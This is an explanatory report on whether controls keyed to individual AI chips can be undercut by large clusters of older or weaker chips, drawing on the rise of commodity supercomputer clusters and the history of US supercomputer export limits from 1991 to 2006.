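# Can controls on advanced AI chips survive large clusters of older ones?

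## What chip controls are and what scaling out means

Controls on AI chips are government rules about who may buy, rent or run the processors that developers use to train and operate AI. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many multiplications and additions at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Analysts often give a computer system's size in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

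Many of the rules are chip-keyed, meaning they apply when a single chip exceeds a set level of performance. A chip below that level falls outside such a rule, however many are connected. A cluster is a set of computers or chips networked to work on one task, and scaling out means gaining computing power by adding machines instead of using faster ones. If a large cluster of slow chips can do the work of a smaller cluster of fast ones, a chip-keyed rule may restrain much less than regulators intended. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US export controls rest on the assumption that restricted buyers will not reach equivalent computing power by combining weaker chips, yet include no means of preventing it.

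### Why governments control chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, which the policy literature calls "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue at length for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. A chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Officials can also count chips and compare their specifications.

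Developers of the most capable models also need so many chips that the buildings are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sites have since grown much larger. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

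Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes a supply chain in which a few firms hold positions that competitors cannot quickly fill. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip that supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A government with authority over a few of these companies can therefore influence most of the world's supply.

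Chip controls matter only if the amount of compute affects what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues argue that it does, citing the growth of training runs. The compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and rose by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, with computing power per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters. Leading companies have therefore been scaling out all along, but with the best chips on the market. Whether scaling out also works for a developer limited to worse chips is a separate question. Sastry and colleagues concede that training on lower-quality chips, or across many data centres, might make large projects harder to detect.

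### Denial and oversight

Governments can use control over chips to deny computing power to a rival, or to find large AI projects so that some authority can inspect, license or stop them. Barnett and Scher (2025) treat these as separate research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They ask whether the US government can keep uncooperative foreign actors from gaining enough compute for dangerous models, and whether governments could sustain a worldwide moratorium through controls on specialised chips. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.

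*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes denying advanced AI chips to terrorists and small pariah states by treating the chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, and inspectors would verify that obsolete chips were scrapped, not quietly resold. Denial is also US policy towards China, with exceptions. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed sales case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 (*The economics of compute export controls*). In November 2026, the government moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, 2026).

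*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of oversight in the form of a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

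Scaling out threatens these aims in different ways. Denial fails once the rival has the computing power, even if the rival got it openly and at ruinous expense. Oversight can still work, provided that the rule covers clusters of slow chips. A cluster that takes three times the electricity and floor space is, if anything, easier to find. The treaty's limit would cover it because the limit counts total computing power, so 16 H100-equivalents can be 16 fast chips or several times as many slow ones.

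Dispersed chips are harder to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000 and train one model across several clusters. Lowering the limit to catch small clusters would soon bring in ordinary consumers, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming processors with 33 H100s. Outside analysts also have an incomplete view now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that relies on satellite images and building permits, and Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%.

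### What "older hardware" can mean

People use the phrase for three different things, and a rule that stops one of them may leave the others alone.

Customers already own chips of earlier generations, such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and new export limits do not take these back. But the stock is finite and it ages. For leading Nvidia designs since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model that used it. Developers stop using older chips at the frontier because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt, so a buyer who can't get newer ones has reason to keep the old ones longer.

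A factory can also make new chips on an older process. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing and is named in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer gives the size of real features on the chip. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's, because US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. The yearly output of factories and memory suppliers limits the supply of these new chips, and that output can grow.

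Finally, a designer may weaken a modern chip until it falls under an export limit. The best-known case is Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market. Only its regulated performance is low, so it would be wrong to call it an older chip. When a rule limits only one quantity, the designer can keep memory and chip-to-chip links strong, and a large cluster may depend on those just as much.

### Inside a cluster

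The processor does the arithmetic. Its peak speed is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy at every tick of the clock, measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just under one petaflop/s.

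Real programs run below the peak because the arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives late from memory. In a cluster, chips must also wait for one another. During ordinary training, each chip or group of chips computes corrections to the model from its own share of the data, then they all combine these corrections before the next step begins. They exchange the corrections over the interconnect, the links between chips. The interconnect's bandwidth is the amount of data it moves per second, and its latency is the delay before a message arrives.

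Useful speed is the speed that remains after accounting for the time chips spend waiting, and utilisation is useful speed as a share of peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their cost estimates. At that rate, 1,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 0.99 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, deliver about half an exaflop/s. Matching that with chips a third as fast would take 3,000 chips if utilisation stayed the same. But the larger cluster has more traffic to exchange, and if utilisation fell to 35%, it would need nearly 4,300. The slower chips and the 35% figure are hypothetical, but the example shows why multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed overstates the useful speed of a large cluster of slow chips, and why a better interconnect can help more than extra processors.

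Every added chip also draws power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Parshall puts a complete server, with its ordinary processors, memory and fans, at about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% at large data centres. Older chips lag most visibly in performance per watt, the FLOP/s that a machine delivers for each watt it draws. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance per watt across AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because operators adopted newer chips. At that rate, an operator who kept the same chips for five years would need about 4.3 times as much electricity as a competitor with current ones for equal computing power.

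### Amdahl's law

More chips and more electricity do not buy speed without limit. The standard argument goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made it in 1967. Take a job that needs 100 hours on one machine, and suppose that one of those hours consists of steps that must follow one another, while the other 99 hours of work split cleanly. With 99 machines the job takes 1 + 99/99 = 2 hours, so 99 machines yield a speed-up of 50. With 990 machines it takes 1.1 hours, a speed-up of 91. No number of machines gets it below one hour. In general, if a share *s* of the work cannot be divided, *N* machines give a speed-up of

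1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*),

which can never exceed 1/*s*.

With machines half as fast, the indivisible steps in the same example would take two hours by themselves. No cluster of these slower machines, however large, would quite match the 99 fast ones.

This limit on scaling out is less severe in practice because the law assumes a job of fixed size. People with bigger clusters usually take on bigger jobs, in which the indivisible share tends to be smaller, and most of the arithmetic in AI training divides very well. The formula also leaves out the time machines spend exchanging messages, which tends to grow with the cluster. For AI training this is usually the more serious obstacle, and engineers can reduce it with faster links or with training methods that communicate less.

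### Number formats

A speed in FLOP/s means little unless you know the format of the numbers. Scientific simulations commonly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks work with much less precise arithmetic. BF16, a common training format, has 16 bits and a precision of only two or three decimal digits, though it covers nearly the same range of sizes as a standard 32-bit number. Another format, FP8, has eight bits.

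Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI. Going from 64 bits to eight takes three halvings, so it makes a chip about eight times as fast. Two machines rated at "one exaflop/s" can therefore differ about eightfold in real capacity if one maker quotes 64-bit speed and the other quotes 8-bit (FP8) speed. The rule fails when a chip has no circuits for the shorter format, and the A100 has none for FP8. Moving from 16-bit numbers to FP8 makes an H100 about twice as fast but doesn't speed up an A100, which doubles the A100's disadvantage on any task that FP8 can handle.

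### The question in two parts

It is unclear how far energy and interconnect can stand in for newer chips. Barnett and Scher list a version of this question among their open problems, asking whether making AI chips in less advanced factories would reduce performance by a factor of 1.3 or a factor of five. If the factor is 1.3, a determined state could make up the loss with somewhat more chips and power. If it is five, the state would need five times as many chips for the same peak performance, along with the links to join them and the power to run them, and denying it newer chips might still delay it by years.

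The other part is what an overseer should measure if the speed of a single chip is a poor guide. One candidate is the total computing power of a cluster. Another is the links between chips, which regulators could cap, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts that a cap would work for long, since researchers at DeepMind have already cut the communication needed for distributed training about a hundredfold. A third is electricity use, but the amount of computing a given power supply supports changes with each generation of hardware. On Parshall's figures, a recent liquid-cooled Nvidia server needs about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about half as much as an H100 server. A limit of one megawatt, measured at the servers, would therefore allow a cluster of about 780 H100s, or the equivalent of 1,500 H100s using the newer servers.

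## How clusters of ordinary processors overtook purpose-built supercomputers

Supercomputing offers the best-known precedent for scaling out. Between about 1989 and 2005, while the United States was limiting exports of fast computers, clusters of mass-market processors displaced most of the machines built specially for scientific work.

Until then, a supercomputer was usually a vector machine, such as the Cray-1 of the 1970s. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and needs fast, expensive memory to keep it supplied. The first vector machines were at least ten times as fast as conventional computers, according to *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005). The four researchers also compiled the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers.

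Most computer scientists thought that even thousands of processors working together would speed up a job by no more than 50 to 100 times, the limit Amdahl's law gives if one or two percent of the work cannot be divided among them. But in March 1988 a team at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, won a prize for speeding up three engineering problems a thousandfold with 1,024 processors, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*.

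### The killer micros

In an online discussion in October 1989, *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989) replied to Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who held that the best microprocessors had already overtaken supercomputers on programs that handle numbers one at a time. Brooks then predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, since these would be both the fastest parts available and cheap. Apart from some error-correcting circuits for the disks, he wrote, "the only custom logic will be the interconnect". The programmer Eric Raymond argued that chips for the volume market become the fastest because a chipmaker with huge sales can spread its development costs over all of them.

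McCalpin had programs that ran more than 100 times faster on a vector supercomputer than on a workstation, and he attributed the difference largely to memory. A typical vector calculation reads two 64-bit numbers and writes one every clock cycle, which moves 24 bytes. Ordinary programs need far less, so a maker of mass-market chips would have little reason to pay for that capacity. Robert Colwell, of the computer maker Multiflow, added that memory was what made supercomputers expensive. McCalpin also doubted that chips designed for machines with two to four processors would work together in the thousands.

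### Linpack and the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks computers by Linpack, a test that times a computer solving a set of linear equations in which every equation can contain every unknown. According to Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, the test began with 100 equations and moved to 1,000. Once computers solved those almost instantly too, operators were allowed to choose any number. All Linpack speeds given here are for 64-bit arithmetic. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 FLOP/s and a teraflop/s is 10^12.

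Letting the operator choose the size of the problem helps clusters. Solving *n* equations takes about 2*n*³/3 operations, but the equations contain only about *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* therefore increases the data fourfold and the arithmetic eightfold. On a big enough problem, the processors spend most of their time calculating, even if the network between them is mediocre.

Many scientific programs do far less arithmetic than Linpack for each number they fetch. The TOP500 now also publishes results for HPCG, a test that resembles these programs more closely. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists the American machine El Capitan at 17.4 petaflop/s, less than one percent of its 1,809 petaflop/s on Linpack.

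Clusters quickly took over the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by Linpack performance. Strohmaier and colleagues counted seven on the list of November 1999 and 294 five years later. By November 2005 there were 360, or 72% of the list, according to *top500 list of worlds fastest* (2005), a copy of the organisers' press release. The number then levelled off, with 359 reported in TOP500's *Highlights* (2006). These counts cover only machines assembled from complete PCs, workstations or servers, so they leave out more tightly integrated designs, many of which also used ordinary processors.

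### Beowulf, ASCI Red and System X

In 1994 managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a workstation that would run at one gigaflop/s and cost $50,000. Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker connected 16 Intel 486 processors with ordinary 10-megabit-per-second Ethernet and called the machine Beowulf. *Computing with Beowulf* (Cohen, 1999) reports that it ran real programs at about 50 megaflop/s, a twentieth of the goal. *Beowulf History* (Merkey) explains that the processors were already too fast for a single Ethernet network to keep up with, so Becker rewrote the network software to spread the traffic over two or more.

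Two other groups reached one gigaflop/s for $50,000 in 1996. Each used 16 processors, as the first Beowulf had, so the twentyfold gain did not come from a larger cluster. The processors were now Pentium Pros, and the Ethernet was ten times as fast.

ASCI Red was a much bigger project. The US Department of Energy wanted to replace underground nuclear tests with simulation, and in 1995 Intel agreed to build the machine for Sandia. Sandia put the contract at $55 million, while Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported $46 million. In December 1996, ASCI Red became the first computer to pass one teraflop/s on Linpack, using 7,264 Pentium Pros. It reached 1.34 teraflop/s the following June with 9,152 of them, and it led the TOP500 until 2000.

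The processors were the same model that went into business PCs, but Intel designed special chips to carry messages between them. A link in this network could move 800 megabytes per second, counting both directions, about 30 times as much as the Ethernet in the 1996 Beowulfs. That was comparable to the 533 megabytes per second at which each pair of processors could reach its own memory. Intel also gave the computing nodes a small operating system. Sandia later took a similar plan to Cray, the leading name in vector machines. The result, Red Storm, was almost exactly the design Brooks had described. It used ordinary AMD processors, and its interconnect was the only proprietary part, according to HPCwire (2012).

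Virginia Tech's System X, built in 2003, went further and bought its network off the shelf too. The university ordered 1,100 Power Mac G5 computers from Apple, each with two processors, and linked them with InfiniBand, a fast network sold by Mellanox. Student volunteers unpacked the machines and helped assemble them. The Vindicator's *Super bargain* put the price at about $7 million, and Virginia Tech Magazine's *GREAT EXPECTATIONS* (2010) gives $6.5 million, including later upgrades. Both figures somewhat understate what the system would normally have cost, because suppliers gave discounts and students worked for free.

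The cluster first ran at 0.8 teraflop/s. After weeks of repairs and tuning it reached 10.28 teraflop/s, which ranked third in the world, behind two machines that had each cost more than ten times as much. Its Linpack run solved a system of 520,000 equations, which takes about two and a half hours at that speed.

### Why ordinary processors improved faster

Raymond's point about volume explains most of this. Companies and households bought microprocessors by the million, which paid for each new generation, whereas makers of vector processors had to recover their costs from a handful of laboratories. *Beowulf*, by Ridge, Becker and colleagues, points out that cluster builders also benefited because PC chips were catching up with scientific workstations in speed while remaining far cheaper.

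Even so, Intel's chips arrived late. Strohmaier and colleagues found them in only six TOP500 systems in November 2000. The Pentium 4 then had much better memory performance, which was part of what McCalpin had thought mass-market chips would lack. By November 2004, Intel processors were in 318 systems.

Free software made the clusters usable. Linux cost nothing, and anyone could adapt it, as Becker did for the network. Merkey recalls that earlier parallel computers had relied on special connecting chips and a programming style peculiar to each vendor, so their software often couldn't be used on later machines. MPI, a standard way for programs on different processors to exchange messages, let scientists run the same code on their next cluster, whoever made its processors.

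Meanwhile, cheap networks and fast ones both became available for clusters. Ethernet was cheap, but a message took around 100 microseconds to arrive. Specialised networks such as Myrinet and InfiniBand performed nearly as well as those inside some integrated supercomputers. TOP500's list of November 2003 allows a rough comparison. A cluster of 1,024 Intel Xeon processors at 1.8 gigahertz, joined by Myrinet, reached 2,207 gigaflop/s. Another had 1,024 Xeons at 2.4 gigahertz, a third faster, but used Gigabit Ethernet and reached only 1,755 gigaflop/s. The better network more than made up for the slower chips. The size of the difference is uncertain, because several other Ethernet clusters are listed with the same score of 1,755 and their owners probably did not all measure it separately.

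Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that clusters offered roughly ten times as much performance per dollar as integrated machines for programs whose processors exchanged little data. Industrial and commercial customers began buying clusters for such work, and IBM and Hewlett-Packard were soon selling most of the clusters on the list.

### The Earth Simulator and Blue Gene/L

Clusters had more trouble with programs that need constant communication between processors, and Beowulf's early successes avoided such programs. At Goddard, a $210,000 cluster of 128 Pentium Pros divided a satellite image into regions in 1.4 hours, while 512 processors of a Cray T3E took 1.8 hours. Cohen attributes the result partly to the Pentium Pros' larger caches and partly to a method that rarely sent data between processors. On the same cluster, a physicist tested 96 models of the universe by giving each processor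 one model, so the processors did not need to communicate. Strohmaier and colleagues found that in the early 2000s clusters still mostly ran many modest jobs side by side. Laboratories kept integrated machines for single problems too large for other systems.

Japan's Earth Simulator, built by NEC for climate and earth science, was the most impressive of those machines. Its 5,120 vector processors reached 35.86 teraflop/s, 88% of their theoretical peak, which put it in first place from 2002 until November 2004. In late 2003 it was still more than two and a half times as fast as the runner-up. It also ran many real applications with unusual efficiency, which set off a debate in the United States about whether relying on commodity processors had been a mistake.

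The Earth Simulator cost about $500 million, including the building and support for NEC's processor development. That is about $14,000 per gigaflop/s on Linpack, roughly 20 times the figure for System X. Few customers could pay so much. By November 2004 only 21 vector machines remained on the TOP500 list, and Tech Monitor calculated that the Earth Simulator was faster than the other 20 combined.

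IBM's Blue Gene/L, which replaced it at the top, was more specialised than an ordinary cluster. IBM chose processors from a line developed for embedded devices because they did more work per watt than the fastest commodity processors, though they were slower. It gave each one little memory, packed them densely and joined them with several specialised networks. Many specialists doubted that such a machine would work as promised. On TOP500's November 2005 list, it had 131,072 processors and a speed of 280.6 teraflop/s.

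| Machine | Processors | Network | Linpack speed (64-bit) | Share of peak | Speed per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 9,152 Pentium Pro | Custom mesh | 1.34 teraflop/s | 73% | 0.15 gigaflop/s |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 5,120 NEC vector | Crossbar | 35.86 teraflop/s | 88% | 7.0 gigaflop/s |
| System X, 2003 | 2,200 PowerPC 970 | InfiniBand | 10.28 teraflop/s | 58% | 4.7 gigaflop/s |
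| Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 131,072 low-power PowerPC | Several custom networks | 280.6 teraflop/s | 76% | 2.1 gigaflop/s |

Blue Gene/L reached a larger share of its peak performance than System X did, even though it had 60 times as many processors to coordinate and each was less than half as fast. It drew 1,433 kilowatts, compared with the 3,200 listed for the Earth Simulator in TOP500 (2003), and delivered about 17 times the Earth Simulator's performance per watt.

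### Cheap processors were not old processors

The cluster builders used some of the newest processors in the world, so their success does not show that a country cut off from the best AI chips could do the same. Intel won the ASCI Red contract before the machine's processor, the Pentium Pro, was on the market. Virginia Tech ordered its G5s before Apple had released them, and Virginia Tech (2003) described them as the world's fastest personal computers. In both cases, cheap mass-produced parts competed with expensive specialised ones, but both kinds were modern.

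ASCI Red shows what happens as processors age. When rivals were about to overtake it, its operators replaced the chips. On the November 2003 list of the 500 fastest computers, it had 5% more processors than in 1997 and was 78% faster. Sandia National Laboratories shut it down in 2006, although it still worked reliably and still ranked among the 500 fastest. According to the lab's *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, newer technology gave more for the money, and the space, power and cooling for the old machine cost too much.

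The field as a whole also gained a great deal from adding processors, but chips were improving at the same time. Strohmaier and colleagues calculated that total performance on the TOP500 grew by a factor of 1.80 a year over the list's first twelve years. The number of processors grew by a factor of 1.29 a year and the speed of each by 1.40. If processor speed had stayed constant, the growth in numbers would have raised performance 13-fold in ten years. The actual rate gives an increase of more than 350-fold.

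The Soviet Union tried to make up for inferior chips by using more of them. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, reports that Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors. Western factories were by then putting well over a million on a chip. Partly for this reason, Soviet designers concentrated on parallel machines, and users put much work into algorithms suited to them. The industry as a whole still fell behind, for political and economic reasons as well as technical ones, but the Russian co-authors considered the effort very successful for high-priority applications. The Soviet case is a closer parallel to the present one than Beowulf is, and it leaves open the possibility that a state could meet a few urgent needs with poor chips while falling behind overall.

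Sales volume now favours specialised chips too. In the 1990s, mass demand improved the processors that anyone could buy. Specialised AI chips now have an enormous market of their own, and much of the money goes to Nvidia, whose best products are subject to the controls. Specialised chips have also spread through scientific computing. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 276 of the 500 systems use accelerators, and 107 of those have Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Custom designs have also returned to the top of the list. LineShine, which in June 2026 became the first Chinese machine to lead it since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017, combines custom processors with a proprietary interconnect, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

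The lessons about the network and the software carry over to AI. Blue Gene/L showed that good links can turn individually slow processors into a very fast computer, and AI training, like Linpack, consists largely of dense arithmetic that is easy to divide among processors. Those links may be harder to obtain than the processors. Goodman and colleagues examined a 1990 Intel supercomputer and judged its message-routing chips the most difficult hardware to acquire, since its processors were on general sale. Even with all the parts, a builder would have needed system software that had taken Intel hundreds of person-years.

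Blue Gene/L's low power consumption is much harder to reproduce with older chips. IBM picked slow processors because they were efficient, whereas older AI chips are usually both slow and inefficient.

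## US export limits on supercomputers, 1991 to 2006

While clusters were taking over scientific computing, the US government was trying to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons programmes. Its rules are the closest precedent for controls based on individual chips. Exporters had to calculate the speed of a single computer and get a licence if it exceeded a limit, which later depended on the buyer's country. Officials raised the limits a thousandfold in ten years and then replaced the measure of speed.

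The effort began in 1984, when the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Johnston (1998) judges in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the arrangement worked until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were then large and few, and buyers could barely run one without long-term help from the manufacturer.

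### How MTOPS worked

In 1991 the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation. An exporter first found how many operations each arithmetic unit in the computer could perform per second, then multiplied that rate by a factor for the length of the numbers:

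*L* = 1/3 + (length in bits)/96

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half.

The bureau applied discounts to computers with many units to allow for time lost exchanging data. The fastest unit counted in full. If the units had separate memories but good data channels between them, the next 31 counted at 75%, the next 32 at 60%, the next 192 at 45% and any others at 30%. A machine with 300 such units of 100 MTOPS each would come to 14,305 MTOPS, less than half of the undiscounted total of 30,000. Slow channels generally reduced the percentages further.

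These discounts applied only to hardware built to work together. The bureau told exporters not to add up the performance of computers joined by a local area network, or by any connection that depended on software. If the same 300 units had sat in 300 desktop computers joined by Ethernet, they would have counted as 300 separate machines of 100 MTOPS each. None would have been a supercomputer, even under the definition in force before 1994. The bureau published this version of the rule in February 1994, the year the first Beowulf cluster was built.

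### The rising limits

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) gives the fullest record of the export limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote it for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Buyers who needed a licence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Nearly all foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Nearly all foreign buyers, for machines now defined as supercomputers |
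| 1996 | 2,000 | Military and weapons-related users in tier 3 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | All other users in tier 3 |
| 1996 | 10,000 | Users in tier 2 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | All users in tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All users in tier 3 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | All users in tier 3 |

In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 included most of Latin America and much of Asia and Africa. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Countries in tier 4, such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

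In 1993, the administration wanted to raise the limit straight from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the compromise of 1,500 to Japanese objections, while Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Under the 1996 rules, exporters themselves judged whether a buyer in tier 3 was military or civilian, and the government approved only 42 licences in 1997, down from 395 in 1995. In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had bought American computers from Silicon Graphics without a licence. The company said the buyers had described the work as environmental science. Press reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than double the limit for military users. According to Johnston, government auditors later calculated that the laboratory could cluster them to reach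 9,000 MTOPS and possibly 14,000, which was above even the civilian limit.

Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. It also required officials to visit the machines after delivery. A visit could show where a computer was but not how it was being used, and China allowed no visits until 1998.

The limits kept rising anyway. From January 1996 to March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The combined speed of the 500 fastest computers was growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, so these buyers could stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier. The officials who set the limits were mostly watching the mass market. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS, for example, matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

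### The lowest level worth controlling

The 1996 limits drew on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart finished it in November 1995. They reasoned that controls have a performance floor, below which computers are so common that tracking them costs more than governments and companies will pay. They also reasoned that a limit is useful only if some important military work needs computers above that floor.

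Goodman and his co-authors put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. They found many American national security programs running at around 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above, so there was still something to protect. The GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) lists the six things that, in their view, made a computer hard to control:

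- its speed
- how easily the owner could upgrade it
- its physical size
- the number sold
- whether resellers handled it
- the price of the cheapest version.

They also thought that a model became uncontrollable after about two years of open sale. By then the first owners were replacing their machines, and the manufacturer no longer knew where the old ones went.

The GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected that the study gave no data showing that computers at these speeds could not be controlled, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The number of sales at which tracking became difficult ranged from 200 units to several thousand. The study also did not establish what China or Russia could do with the machines, although the departments had asked for this. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the necessary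 information.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, answered the first objection at a September 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said the market had since developed as the study predicted, and gave rough sales figures. Manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above that. If a few thousand machines are enough to make control impractical, his figures support a floor of several thousand MTOPS.

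The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of a congressional investigation into China's acquisition of American technology, sorts 192 US military applications by the speed of the computers that ran them. Eighty-five ran below 7,000 MTOPS, eight between 7,000 and 10,000, 77 between 10,000 and 30,000, and 22 on faster machines. A limit of 7,000 MTOPS thus covered the computers used for more than half of these applications, and a limit of 30,000 covered those used for about a ninth.

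These counts overstate what a foreign laboratory would have needed. They record the computers that American researchers had, and researchers tend to use the fastest machine available. A slower machine can often do the same work, but it takes longer or gives less detailed results. Reinsch told the senators that the United States had designed the weapons then in its arsenal on computers below 1,000 MTOPS.

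Stanford's follow-up study of April 1998, by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, proposed rating each computer at the highest speed its owner could later reach by adding processors. This would have closed one gap in the rules, but a buyer could still have linked several complete computers. The GAO's staff told the same Senate hearing that experts disagreed about how well such linking worked. Goodman's group did not think at the time that clustering alone should determine the limits.

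### The GAO's findings in December 2000

Two years later the GAO was much blunter, titling its report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The limit for China, Russia and the rest of tier 3 had just risen to 28,000 MTOPS. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that people were building clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had confirmed this in February 2000. Anyone could therefore build a cluster with two and a half times the performance limit from computers that needed no licence.

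The White House based the 28,000 MTOPS limit on single computers. Industry expected to sell an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS in large numbers from early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly above that. Their report to Congress discussed clusters but did not mention that existing ones exceeded the new limit. Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

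Livermore also estimated that the clusters performed up to a third as well as the best parallel computers sold complete, and that joining the machines added only 10 to 30% to their price. If "a third as well" means a third of the useful speed at the same MTOPS rating, a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS would have done the work of a complete machine rated at about 23,000. That is slightly below the limit of 28,000, so comparing the cluster's full 70,000 with the limit may have exaggerated the problem. The GAO cautioned that multiplying one computer's rating by the number in the cluster gives too high a figure. But nothing in the rules prevented a buyer from making the cluster three times as large.

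Officials at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. A working computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between processors, disks and archives. Manufacturers supplied software for this with their machines, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of it by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of a problem for India and China than for the United States, because both countries had plenty of cheap skilled labour.

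Some programs did not suit clusters, either because no one could divide the work or because a commander in battle needed the answer immediately. The House Select Committee said in 1999 that nobody had shown how much time and money it would take to adapt major defence programs to linked commodity processors. By then, though, the United States was researching such systems for its nuclear stockpile.

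### The alternatives to MTOPS

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS had become a poor measure even of single computers. It took too little account of how fast a processor could reach its memory, and an expert meeting in 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The GAO collected 12 possible reforms but did not assess whether they were feasible.

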